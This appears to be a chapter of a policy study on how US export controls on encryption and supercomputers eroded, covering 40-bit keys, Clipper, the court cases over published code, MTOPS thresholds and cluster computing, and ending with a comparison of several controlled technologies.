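Most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, such as their web browser, and in the 1990s that software was usually American. So even after the methods were widely available, well-made products that included them were still scarce, and the US government could control those products.

Export law treated encryption as a munition. A company needed a licence for each sale and had to name the final customer, and approval could take months. Unlike the controls on satellite images of Israel, the munitions law did not require officials to consider what foreign companies were selling, so the State Department could refuse a sale even if the customer could easily buy something equivalent elsewhere.

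Congress asked the National Research Council to study the policy. The council's *Export Controls* (1996) reported that more than half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States. A government study that year found no general-purpose software with built-in encryption from any foreign manufacturer.

Critics of the controls cited a survey by the company Trusted Information Systems that had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. But most of the products on the internet were separate security programs, which were less convenient than encryption built into a word processor or browser. The council also read the manuals of some foreign products and found basic mistakes. A Danish program used DES but restricted the characters that users could type as a key, which would leave many users with the equivalent of a key shorter than 40 bits. The council had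 no reason to think that similar American programs were better on average.

American companies made about half their sales to foreign customers, and selling strong encryption at home and a weaker version abroad meant extra marketing, support and maintenance. It also made it clear to foreign customers that they were getting an inferior product. Many companies therefore sold the exportable version to everyone.

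### The 40-bit deal

In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department reached an agreement with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software. The agreement let products that used either of two company ciphers get quick export approval if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. The rules also allowed public keys of up to 512 bits for exchanging those 40-bit keys.

The National Research Council could find no analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and thought it was probably a political compromise. A personal computer of 1992 could find a 40-bit key in about a month, according to Diffie and Landau. Even so, the deal carried some risk for the NSA. Interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record, and encryption interferes with that selection. If even a few percent of the world's messages had used 40-bit keys, the agency would have had trouble picking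 out the interesting ones.

The 40-bit rule, like the limits on exported computers in the same period, set a fixed limit while the technology kept improving. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French institute INRIA, found the key that encrypted a test order sent with Netscape's browser. The search took eight days on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. Six months later an MIT student did the same in eight days with a single machine.

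### Printed code and the courts

Philip Zimmermann, a programmer new to cryptography, wrote an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. A federal grand jury in California investigated for more than a year and then dropped the case without explanation. Diffie and Landau suspect that a book published by MIT Press contributed to the decision. It contained the program's entire source code, printed in a typeface that scanners could read easily, so a foreign buyer could scan the pages and have a working program. The government didn't try to stop the book, which would have meant arguing that the constitutional right to free speech didn't protect it.

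The State Department let a book of encryption code leave the country but refused to let Philip Karn export a diskette containing the same code. A federal court in Washington accepted the government's argument that a diskette made it easier for foreigners to encrypt their messages. Karn pointed out that the methods were already available abroad, but the judge regarded that as a foreign policy dispute and declined to rule on it.

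Other judges were more sympathetic. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, argued that he had a right to publish his encryption code online without a licence. He won in a district court and again, by two votes to one, in a federal appeals court in May 1999. The appeals court then withdrew its opinion for a rehearing, which never took place because the government changed the rules. In Ohio the law professor Peter Junger lost his case in 1998, but another appeals court ruled in April 2000 that the constitution protects source code. It added that national security might still justify some regulation, and sent the case back to the lower court.

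No final court ruling struck down the export controls, and the Supreme Court never ruled on them. The lawsuits probably still mattered, because they gave the government a reason to change the rules before it could lose in court.

### Clipper and the search for a spare key

In 1993 the government tried a different approach, called Clipper. It used an 80-bit key, which takes about 17 million times as long to find as a DES key, and companies could export it. In exchange, federal agencies would hold a copy of every key, split between them, so that investigators could still listen to calls. Clipper became an official standard in 1994, but hardly anyone bought it. Foreign customers presumably had little interest in a telephone whose calls the American government could decrypt.

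The next attempt relied on export licences. From late 1996, companies could export 56-bit encryption products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for someone other than the user to obtain the key, so that the government could read the encrypted data.

In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, showed how little protection a 56-bit key gave. It had spent less than $250,000 on a machine with about 1,800 custom chips. The machine found a DES key in 56 hours, after trying roughly a quarter of the possibilities. This machine, the second in the table, cost about three times as much as the MIT student's computer but was more than 100,000 times as fast, because its chips did nothing except test DES keys.

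That increase in speed offset almost 17 bits of key length in two and a half years. Ordinary computers were doubling in speed roughly every two years, and each doubling offsets only one bit. Anyone who judged the safety of DES by the computers on sale would have badly overestimated it, even though Diffie and Hellman had warned about special-purpose machines 21 years earlier.

### The rules of January 2000

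In September 1998, two months after the demonstration, the government dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit products. By then customers wanted 128 bits. The administration persuaded the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate export controls, to exempt mass-market encryption only up to 64 bits. European governments might have cooperated more, but at about this time they learned of Echelon, an American-led surveillance network that many Europeans suspected of commercial spying, and they now wanted strong encryption for themselves.

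In 1999, a House bill to loosen encryption controls had 258 co-sponsors, well over half the chamber. Diffie and Landau write that it passed five committees on its way to a vote. But the Congressional Research Service notes that two of those committees' versions would have allowed strict controls to continue, so the bill's prospects were weaker than Diffie and Landau's description suggests.

The administration agreed to relax its export rules before the House could vote. Vice President Al Gore announced the change on 16 September 1999, and the new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. Companies could export retail products with keys of any length after a single government review, except to seven countries that the United States accused of sponsoring terrorism. People posting free source code online generally only had to notify the government. Officials kept more control over specialised products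 for foreign governments and over equipment for protecting large communications networks, the main targets of American interception. When the European Union ended most of its controls that summer, the United States loosened its rules again to match.

### What the delay achieved

According to the National Research Council, the purpose of export controls had always been to slow the spread of strong encryption. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would be able to read less and less in the long run. Licence applications also let them see what companies were developing and influence it.

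The policy partly achieved that aim. The council concluded that the controls had "a nontrivial impact in retarding the use of cryptography worldwide". But it noted that major powers already had their own practically unbreakable encryption, so the controls had no effect on some of the most important targets. It also noted that few Americans used encryption, although no law stopped them, so some of the delay abroad must have come from lack of interest.

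Diffie and Landau conclude in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. That overstates what the controls themselves achieved, because for much of that time hardly any civilians wanted strong encryption. The controls faced a harder test from 1977, when the government published DES. They still had a noticeable effect for about twenty years, which is a long time for restrictions on a published method.

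Diffie and Landau's main complaint is that export controls limited encryption inside the United States. They argue that officials came to use the controls at least as much for this purpose as to limit encryption abroad, without having to ask Congress for a law. The National Research Council described the same effect but attributed it to companies' commercial decisions. Netscape's boxed browser offered Americans 128-bit encryption, for example, but most of them downloaded the free version, which was limited to 40 bits because foreigners could download it too. Microsoft planned to ship Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module that Americans could replace, though many wouldn't bother.

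The export rules also harmed software whose main job wasn't secrecy. Kerberos, a system that checks whether users are who they say they are, also contained a little code for encrypting messages. Most sites that distributed it removed all the encryption code to avoid breaking the rules, which made it harder to use Kerberos for checking identities.

This effect is easier to establish than whether officials intended it. Either way, the controls most affected people without the skill or money to arrange their own encryption, such as small companies that used what came with their software. Large governments could hire cryptographers.

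By the late 1990s that advantage was weakening as well. A growing share of software was open source, so anyone could read and modify the code. If an American operating system was exported without encryption, foreign programmers could add it. The National Research Council's *Policy Options for the Future* (1996) had advised against abolishing the controls immediately, but warned that it would become increasingly difficult to keep them even as effective as they were.

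The NSA approved the 2000 changes, knowing they would make more foreign messages unreadable. After the attacks of September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption. Neither the Bush administration nor anyone else in Congress supported him, and he dropped the idea within weeks.

### Weak ciphers that stayed in use

Export controls left weak encryption in software. In the 1990s, engineers programmed web servers to accept export-grade ciphers so that foreign browsers could connect. Many servers still accepted these ciphers in 2015, when researchers disclosed FREAK, an attack that exploited them.

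When a browser contacts a secure website, the two agree on a cipher. An attacker on the network between them changes the browser's request to ask for export-grade encryption. The server replies with a 512-bit RSA key, the longest that the 1992 rules allowed, and many browsers accepted it because of a bug. The attacker then finds the key's two prime factors, which by 2015 took several hours on rented computers and cost about $100. Servers often reused the same key, so one calculation could expose many connections. A second attack, Logjam, used export-grade settings in another method of exchanging keys.

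The victims included people who had never needed an export-grade product. Criminals could use the limit against Americans with modern browsers fifteen years after the government had abandoned it.

### A barrier that keeps moving

Factoring a 512-bit number had once been a serious research project. RSA Data Security published a series of large numbers as challenges, and the records show how the limit has moved:

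| Number | Length | Factored | Method of working |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-155 | 512 bits | August 1999 | Researchers' computers |
| RSA-240 | 795 bits | December 2019 | Free software on computer clusters |
| RSA-250 | 829 bits | February 2020 | Free software on computer clusters |
| RSA-260 | 862 bits | 3 September 2026 | AI agents and graphics processors |
| RSA-896 | 896 bits | 19 September 2026 | AI agent and graphics processors |

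These lengths aren't comparable with those in the first table. Mathematicians know ways of factoring that are much faster than trying every possible factor, so RSA needs longer keys for the same protection. Cook's *New RSA number factored* equates the protection of an 862-bit RSA key with that of a 74-bit key for an ordinary cipher.

The 2020 record stood for more than six years, until Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, announced the next record in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). Weis had used the company's Claude model to adapt existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs). The job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*), equivalent to roughly 1,100 GPUs running at once. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reported that the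 GPUs would otherwise have been idle.

The mathematics and the software already existed. CADO-NFS, the program used to set the 2020 record, was free to download, as SciTechDaily reported at the time. The hard part was making such software run efficiently on different hardware, and an AI agent could now do much of that work.

Better methods also lower the barrier to dangerous capabilities, even without more chips. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found more efficient ways to factor 1024-bit RSA keys and to forge signatures made with them. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2048 bits or more remained secure. Anthropic's Mythos model found an attack on a newer system, HAWK, a proposed digital signature system meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK would need keys twice as long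 to regain its former level of security. According to *notes on the anthropic cryptographic blogpost*, the person running that experiment had no particular expertise in cryptography.

Users can usually respond by switching to longer keys, which takes far less computation than an attacker needs to catch up. But longer keys protect only new messages. An eavesdropper who copied a file encrypted with the old key can keep it until finding that key becomes practical.

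## Supercomputers: ordinary machines passed the export threshold

A foreign buyer could scan an encryption program from a printed book, but a supercomputer was much harder to obtain. In the early 1980s the fastest computers cost millions of dollars, very few companies made them, and owners relied on the maker's engineers to keep them running. Governments that wanted to limit access to computing power could control a scarce physical machine, as they can now with AI chips.

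Western governments restricted supercomputers for half a century and never lost control of the most powerful ones. But ordinary computers kept passing the speed that defined a supercomputer under the rules, and the United States raised that threshold almost a thousandfold in ten years.

### From CoCom to MTOPS

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep technology with military uses from the Soviet bloc. The members agreed on a list of restricted goods and could stop one another's sales. Until the mid-1980s, an American company needed explicit approval to sell almost any computer to a communist country.

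Personal computers made that impractical. Factories around the world were producing millions of them, and anyone could buy one in a shop. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, recounts that the government lifted export controls on the first of these machines in January 1985 and focused on controlling the fastest computers.

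By 1984 Japan was making supercomputers too, and it agreed with the United States to coordinate sales, including those to non-communist countries that CoCom's rules didn't cover. The agreement at first applied to about ten named machines, and its terms were secret, so manufacturers came to think the decisions were arbitrary. In 1991 the governments stopped naming machines and defined a supercomputer as any computer rated at 195 MTOPS or more. Buyers in risky countries had to accept safeguards such as round-the-clock surveillance of the machine.

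MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, measures a computer's speed, unlike the thresholds in AI laws, which count total operations. Officials calculated it from the computer's specifications, mainly how many operations its processors could perform each second and the length of the numbers they handled. They didn't have to test the machine or consider its software. The Cray-1, a supercomputer of the 1970s, had a top speed of roughly 160 MTOPS.

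Japan also limited how fast the United States could loosen the rules. In 1993 the US government wanted to raise the threshold to 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan would not go above 1,500.

### How well the Cold War controls worked

Goodman and his co-authors judged the controls "effective beyond reasonable expectations". They knew of few cases in which a hostile country had secretly acquired and used a Western high-performance computer. The most powerful machine the Soviet Union put into series production, the Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, needed ten processors to reach 94 million operations per second, well short of the much older Cray-1.

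This evidence is weaker than it looks, because successful smuggling leaves few traces. The Soviet Union was also bad at making chips, so its computers might have lagged without any controls. And the US government sometimes approved sales, including several large Control Data machines for the Soviet oil and gas industries in the 1970s.

William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, told senators in 1998 that the rules had helped keep out big machines that needed a lot of support but had failed to stop smaller computers that companies sold cheaply and by the thousand (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *GAO Report on High Performance Computers*, hearing record, 1999). Reinsch was defending looser controls at the time, but his account fits what happened later.

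The controls also encouraged at least one country to build its own machines. In 1986 the Indian weather bureau received an American Cray X-MP under safeguards that kept other Indian scientists from using it. Indian institutes responded by combining Western processors sold on the open market. Their Param 8600 of 1992 had a top speed of 1.5 billion operations per second, about nine times that of the Cray-1. By 1995 more than 30 Param machines were running in India and five other countries, including Russia.

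### Three premises and two bounds

CoCom closed in 1994, and American officials had to decide what a supercomputer control was still for. Goodman and colleagues argued that it made sense only if three premises were true:

1. Some important military tasks need a high-performance computer, and nobody can do them properly without one.
2. Some countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to carry out those tasks.
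3. The computers have features that let governments control them.

Without the first two, there is no reason for the control. Without the third, there is no way to enforce it.

They turned the first and third premises into numbers. The lower bound of controllability is the performance of the best computer that a country of concern can get despite export controls, either by building it or by buying one that exporters can't track. The upper bound is the least computing power needed for a dangerous task above that level. A threshold between the two can keep the task out of reach while restricting only computers that can be controlled. Once the lower bound passes the upper bound, no threshold can do this.

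Finding the upper bound required asking engineers an unfamiliar question: what is the slowest computer you could manage with? The answer tends to fall over time because better methods need fewer operations, as in AI training. It can also be surprisingly low. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, was designed on a Cray rated at only 958 MTOPS.

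Goodman's team reviewed about 700 Pentagon applications in roughly three months, but had time to interview the engineers behind only a small fraction. Many of the applications needed less than 1,000 MTOPS. One group that still seemed possible to protect began at about 7,000 MTOPS and included radar image processing and acoustic sensor design. Another began at about 10,000 and included military weather forecasting. The lower bound for a threshold in mid-1995 was 4,000 to 5,000, so one between 5,000 and 7,000 could still work.

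When the lower bound reached 7,000, the control would no longer protect the first group of tasks but would still protect the second. A control like this fails gradually, covering fewer tasks each year.

The export threshold had already stopped covering the tasks that originally justified it. In 1995 a country could design a working nuclear weapon, or do basic codebreaking, on computers that nobody could control. A 1998 Energy Department study found that India and Pakistan might now get more out of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS for their weapons programmes, because their nuclear tests that May had given them data to work with. Machines in that range were below the lower bound of what could be controlled.

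In 1998 a follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, concluded that controls were still viable but much weaker than before. Many military applications existed, but it was hard to find one that was extremely important, likely to interest a country of concern, and dependent on a computer that governments could still control.

### Seven factors of controllability

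The lower bound is partly a matter of judgement, since a government willing to spend more can track more machines. Goodman and colleagues named seven factors that affect the difficulty, most of which also matter for AI chips:

| Factor | What makes control harder | Example from 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Less powerful machines need less help from the maker | The largest systems still needed the maker's experts to install and run them |
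| Scalability | Owners can add processors without telling anyone | The Cray CS6400 accepted new processors while it was running |
| Size | Small machines are easy to move and need no special room | Some powerful systems fitted in a rack or on a desk |
| Number made | Makers lose track of their machines | Makers thought tracking became difficult somewhere between 200 and several thousand |
| Sources of the technology | More companies and governments have to cooperate | Dozens of independent companies made personal computers |
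| Distribution channels | A dealer may know the buyer when the maker doesn't | Digital Equipment dealt directly only with large corporate customers |
| Development time | Frequent new models put old ones on the second-hand market | A new generation of high-end workstations appeared every 18 to 24 months |

Scalable machines were especially hard to control with a rule based on performance at the time of sale. In 1994 a Silicon Graphics server cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with the maximum of 18. A buyer could import the small version without attracting attention and add processors later.

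The paper estimated that exports of such a machine became uncontrollable about two years after it went on sale. By then, many were in use and owners were beginning to resell them. The paper conceded that one year might be more accurate for some models.

### Checking the forecast

Goodman and colleagues predicted that the lower bound would reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. The first prediction was fairly safe because, under their two-year rule, the machines that would set the bound in 1997 were already coming onto the market in 1995.

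It seems to have been about right. Reinsch told the senators in September 1998 that companies had sold a few thousand computers rated between 5,000 and 10,000 MTOPS, about the number at which makers expected to lose track of them. They had sold only some hundreds rated above 10,000.

The prediction for 2000 is harder to check, because there is no similar count of sales. In February 2000 the government announced a limit of 20,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers in the riskier countries, so officials had given up on controlling sales to them at 16,000 almost exactly when the authors expected. But the officials were drawing on the same authors' work, so this isn't independent confirmation.

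In January 1996, the government sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan could buy any computer without a licence, while countries such as Iran and North Korea could buy practically none. In the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, civilian buyers needed a licence only for computers above 7,000 MTOPS, and military buyers only for those above 2,000.

The 7,000 figure was consistent with the Stanford study, but the 2,000 figure was less than half the level that the study described as uncontrollable. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) that officials couldn't explain how they had chosen the lower figure.

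The table shows how the limit changed. Figures from 1996 onward are for third-tier countries, and those for 1996 and 2000 are the higher limit for civilian buyers.

| Year | Limit (MTOPS) | Multiple of previous limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | – |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 |
| 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 |
| 2000 | 28,000 | 4.0 |
| 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 |
| 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 |

Over ten years the limit rose by a factor of 974, nearly doubling every year. Faster chips alone can't account for this, because at the rate Reinsch cited, a doubling every 18 months, their performance would have grown only about 100-fold. Much of the remaining factor of ten presumably came from manufacturers putting more processors into each machine. The 2002 limit of 190,000 MTOPS, for example, matched the rating of a server with 32 Intel Itanium chips, each rated at 6,500 on its own.

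The government raised the export limit in jumps, often after industry complained. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee challenged him to raise the limit because the company's workstations now counted as supercomputers. Clinton had promised computer executives a change, according to *U.S. Agency Faults Study on Exports of Computers* (Gerth, 1998). The limit took more than four years to quadruple, then tripled between August 2000 and January 2001.

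The last increase came before many companies had anything to sell under the new limit. IT World Canada reported that GAO had surveyed ten companies and found only one with a 32-chip Itanium system. GAO called the decision "analytically weak" and apparently premature. The limit on satellite images of Israel, by contrast, lagged years behind foreign competitors.

Still, ordinary computers did catch up with the older limits. In 1998 a personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip was rated at about 408 MTOPS, twice the 1992 definition of a supercomputer. By 2004, McLoughlin and Fergusson write, most new desktops were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. Lobbying affected when the government raised the limit, but by 2004 the 1996 limit would have required a licence to send many ordinary desktops to a Chinese university.

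Meanwhile, the fastest machines stayed scarce. In mid-1995 at least 250 computers worldwide were above the lower bound. American companies exported 3,967 computers of more than 2,000 MTOPS between January 1996 and September 1997. Only 56 of these exceeded 13,000 MTOPS, and only one of the 56 went to a third-tier country.

### Why clusters defeated the measure

The rules rated one computer at a time. A cluster is a group of ordinary computers connected by a network, with software that divides a job among them. Each computer could be legal to export, and the software was free on the internet. Officials had no approved way to calculate the MTOPS of a whole cluster.

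Eighteen of those Pentium II computers add up to about 7,350 MTOPS. Under the 1996 rules, a civilian buyer in China could not import a single machine that powerful without a licence. Twenty desktops from 2004, at 10,000 MTOPS each, add up to 200,000 MTOPS, which exceeds even the 2002 limit.

These totals exaggerate what a cluster can do. Computers working on one problem usually have to exchange results, and the networks of 1995 were 10 to 100 times worse at this than the connections inside a supercomputer. That hardly matters if the job splits into independent parts, as in Damien Doligez's search for Netscape's 40-bit key that year, where each workstation could try its own share of the keys. But in weather forecasting, conditions in one place affect the places next to it, so the computers spend much of their time waiting for one another. In tests of scientific programs, many ran faster on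 8 to 12 workstations, but few gained much from adding more.

Goodman and colleagues therefore left clusters out of their lower bound, but warned that the technology was developing quickly. Even before clusters could do everything a supercomputer could, they were a problem for the measure, because a cluster and a supercomputer might have the same total MTOPS when only the supercomputer was any good for forecasting the weather.

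By 2001, GAO, the Pentagon's Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, had all recommended dropping MTOPS. One proposal was to restrict the network equipment that links computers into clusters instead. But most of it was cheap and available from other countries, and American companies thought only the most advanced connections could be controlled.

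In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, which had replaced CoCom, adopted a new measure called adjusted peak performance, which counts high-precision arithmetic in trillions of operations per second. Critics had already objected that such a change would only replace one theoretical speed with another.

### American computers at weapons laboratories

The 1996 rules made exporters responsible for working out whether a buyer was civilian or military. Approved licences for high-performance computers fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997. American companies sold 77 of these computers to China in the first 21 months under the rules, all without individual licences.

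Some machines soon reached users they were not meant for. The Russian nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov, where Soviet scientists had designed their hydrogen bomb, obtained IBM computers (17 according to GAO, 16 according to McLoughlin and Fergusson) after Washington had refused several applications to sell computers for nuclear work. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. After two years of negotiations, Russia agreed to move the computers to a commercial computing centre that opened in Sarov.

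In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor for Sun Microsystems allegedly sold a computer without a licence to a Chinese army weapons research institute in Changsha. The computer went back to the United States that November. Export rules put Hong Kong in a less restricted tier than the rest of China, and Sun was selling through an intermediary, which was one of the weaknesses on the Stanford list.

Congress reacted in 1997 by requiring exporters to notify the government before selling a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. Agencies then had ten days to object. The Commerce Department also had to inspect each of these computers after delivery.

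The inspectors couldn't keep up, completing 104 of the 390 inspections required for fiscal year 1998, according to GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*. All 104 were satisfactory. By January 2002 the backlog was about 700 inspections, some for computers no longer powerful enough to be worth controlling. China hadn't allowed any inspections before 1998, and an American official said in 2002 that it was still denying access to advanced computers with potential military uses.

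Inspections confirmed that a computer was where the buyer said it was, but experts at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that an owner could easily hide what the machine was doing.

### The argument over the Stanford study

GAO's 1998 report criticised the study behind the new rules on two grounds. First, the study gave no empirical evidence or analysis for its claim that computers below certain levels were uncontrollable. It didn't calculate what tracking the machines would cost, and its limits were vague, such as the range from 200 to several thousand units. Second, it didn't assess how countries such as China could use the computers for military purposes, although the government had asked for this.

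Seymour Goodman, the principal author, replied that the team had plenty of evidence and had done a comprehensive analysis, though it "focused on the availability of U.S.-built systems", as Gerth reported. The authors said they had skipped the military assessment because the government lacked the right information. At the U.S. Senate hearing, GAO's Harold Johnson accepted that they couldn't have done that assessment without data only the government could provide.

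GAO and Goodman's team asked different questions about availability. GAO wanted to know whether China or India could buy equivalent computers from foreign manufacturers, and found that they mostly couldn't. American companies dominated the market, and their main competitors were in Japan and Germany, which had similar export controls. China, India and Russia were building computers of only about 2,000 to 2,500 MTOPS, apart from an unconfirmed Chinese claim of 13,000. Goodman's team wanted to know whether export controls could still contain American computers once companies had sold thousands of them around the world.

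GAO's own findings support Goodman on how the leak could happen. Foreign officials told its investigators that they didn't enforce American rules on reselling computers exported from the United States without a licence. A Chinese buyer might therefore find an American machine in Europe even if no European company made a comparable one.

GAO was right that the study hadn't shown how often this happened or why two years was the right estimate. GAO later told Congress that it couldn't judge the limits announced in July 1999, because no law or regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable".

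The United States lost control of supercomputers mainly because its own companies were selling so many powerful machines. Unlike with satellite images, foreign companies had little to do with it, because the United States still dominated the market.

### The case for tighter control

In May 1999 a House committee led by Representative Christopher Cox published its findings on technology transfers to China. It argued that China had stolen American warhead designs and that American computers might help it use them without further nuclear tests (U.S. House Select Committee, 1999). A year earlier, the Energy Department had found that fast computers would benefit China's nuclear programme more than any other, especially under a test ban.

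The committee also reported that Chinese users were clustering less powerful machines, and that the line between private and state-owned companies was too blurred for exporters to identify military buyers. It wanted computers to be tested for how well they worked in clusters before export, the threat to be assessed every year, and other countries that made computers to adopt similar rules. It also said the United States should lower the limit for Chinese buyers if China refused proper inspections.

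The committee had a good case that the computers mattered, which supports the first two Stanford premises. Its case for the third was weaker, because better inspections could help with a few hundred large machines but not with thousands of small ones. The Clinton administration agreed that China should use the computers only for commercial purposes, but said no country would accept inspections without notice. Two months after the committee's report, the administration announced that the limit for civilian buyers would rise from 7,000 to 12,300 MTOPS.

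Reinsch's main argument for looser rules was that exports brought in about half the revenue of American computer companies, which the Pentagon needed to keep healthy. This was a weak reason to sell to China in particular, because even in 2004 China bought only about 3 percent of American exports of computers and components.

Congress kept its reporting and inspection requirements. President Clinton recommended repealing them as he left office in January 2001, but the House voted 217 to 207 against repeal in May 2003. The law also still required the president to justify each new limit. By June 2006, many ordinary desktops were faster than the limit of ten years earlier, yet that month GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) criticized the latest justification as incomplete.

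## Which features predicted erosion

The United States kept the fastest computers scarce for half a century, but its health officials achieved little by closing public access to their pooled genetic results, because similar data remained available elsewhere. The table compares the six cases on features that might explain such differences. It also includes fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that sustain a nuclear weapon's chain reaction, because governments have controlled it for longer than most things.

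The last column gives the number of years from the start of a control until a determined outsider could get much the same result anyway. The dates involve some judgement. Some cases have two figures because they involved two controls that lasted different lengths of time.

| Case | Nearly free to copy? | Produced by ordinary civilian activity? | Independent suppliers | Civilian demand | Substitute or inference | Withheld or degraded? | Fixed limit? | Years to erosion |
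|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face databases | Yes | Yes | Anyone posting photos | Huge for photos | Friends' photos, rival search engines | Withheld | No | 3–6 |
| Satellite images | Yes, once sold | No | Two countries, later many | Moderate | Foreign images | Mostly degraded | Yes | Over 30 for 1-metre images; 13 for the limit on Israel |
| GPS accuracy | Yes, by broadcast | No | One signal, many correction services | Large | Corrections from a known point | Degraded | Yes | 5 or less |
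| Genomic data | Yes | Partly | Many laboratories | Large in research | Other copies, relatives' DNA | Withheld | No | 0 for pooled results |
| Encryption | Yes | No | Many, but mostly American in ordinary software | Small, then huge | Free and foreign programs | Degraded | Yes | About 20 for products; 3 for 40-bit keys |
| Supercomputers | No | Eventually | Few at the top | Small at the top, huge below | Clusters, for some jobs | Withheld | Yes, often raised | Under 4 for the limits of the early and mid-1990s; none yet for the fastest machines |
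| Fissile material | No | Partly, in power stations | Few | Moderate | None | Withheld, or supplied under inspection | No | Over 50 so far; perhaps 10–30 for the means of enriching uranium |

### What separated fast erosion from slow

Free copying makes erosion hard to reverse, but it predicts poorly how soon erosion will happen. Anyone could copy the DES cipher after it was published in 1977, yet export controls slowed the spread of encryption for about twenty years. Satellite images are also easy to copy, but 1-metre images stayed scarce for more than thirty years.

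It mattered more whether users could get the same result without going through the controller. When NIH closed its files in 2008, journals were still printing pooled results, so the closure was ineffective from the first day. By contrast, in 1996 a foreign company still could not buy a word processor with strong built-in encryption anywhere.

This explanation is nearly circular, since a control erodes when people find a way around it. The explanation is useful only if officials could have seen the bypass beforehand, and often they could. Beser and Parkinson described how to correct the GPS signal nearly nine years before the Pentagon degraded it. The US government itself published DES. Officials can therefore treat a known bypass as a warning sign when they adopt a control.

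Fixed limits failed sooner where the technology improved faster. If a limit is *k* times the performance anyone can easily buy, and that performance doubles every *d* years, ordinary products will reach the limit after *d* × log₂ *k* years. With a doubling every 18 months, a limit at twice the ordinary level lasts 18 months, one at ten times lasts about five years, and one at a hundred times lasts about ten. Officials can make a limit last longer by setting it higher, but then it protects fewer tasks.

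The formula fits the supercomputer limit of 7,000 MTOPS reasonably well. In mid-1995 the lower bound of controllability was 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS, so the formula predicts that ordinary machines would reach 7,000 during 1996, close to the Stanford forecast. The limit on images of Israel lasted much longer because foreign satellites improved slowly. The problem has returned with AI chips, whose fixed thresholds have needed repeated adjustment, according to Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence*.

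The two GPS signals give the clearest comparison between degrading something and withholding it. Civilians soon corrected the degraded signal, but they still couldn't access the encrypted one. But withholding works only if the controller has the only copy, which NIH did not.

In several of the longest-lasting controls, users also kept needing the controller after delivery. A military GPS receiver needs keys, and the largest supercomputers needed the maker's engineers, whereas someone who has downloaded a photograph or a genome needs nothing more from its owner. The National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991) called such supercomputers "high-walls" products. Companies made them by the tens or hundreds, could identify each one by its serial number, and often trained the users and maintained the machine for its whole life. The panel thought the threat of losing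 this support would discourage Soviet buyers from misusing larger computers.

### Why civilian demand is a weaker guide

Large civilian markets often accompanied erosion. They gave companies a reason to build GPS correction stations and sell fast computers by the thousand, and gave exporters a reason to lobby against the rules.

But the nuclear industry has a large civilian market too. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, inspects more than 200 light-water reactors, the most common type of power reactor (Mark Hibbs in Squassoni, ed., *The Next Fifty Years of Nuclear Proliferation*, 2021). These reactors normally use uranium enriched to only about 5 percent, and operators have to shut them down to refuel, which makes it harder to remove fuel unnoticed.

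It matters whether the civilian product is the same as the dangerous one. Reactor fuel isn't ready for use in a bomb, but a fast desktop computer can run a weapons program without any changes. The researchers Vaynman and Volpe draw a similar distinction, as described in War on the Rocks. Missile silos are large, fixed and fairly easy to tell apart from civilian buildings, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. An inspector in a biotechnology plant may also see valuable trade secrets. According to War on the Rocks, this is only part of the reason the treaty banning biological weapons has no permanent inspection system, since talks on one also failed over ordinary political disputes.

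It is harder to judge whether bottlenecks were more likely to erode when civilians produced the scarce data by accident. Face databases are the only clear example. That bottleneck eroded quickly, but this may have other explanations, including that no law stopped companies from collecting the photographs.

### Can governments control only physical things?

Vermeer concluded that information is far harder to govern than physical things, and that effective controls usually concentrate on the physical. The study compared four technologies:

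| Technology | Dangerous? | Hard to develop? | Equipment or materials that governments can control? | Dual-use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Less and less | Yes | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | Yes | No |

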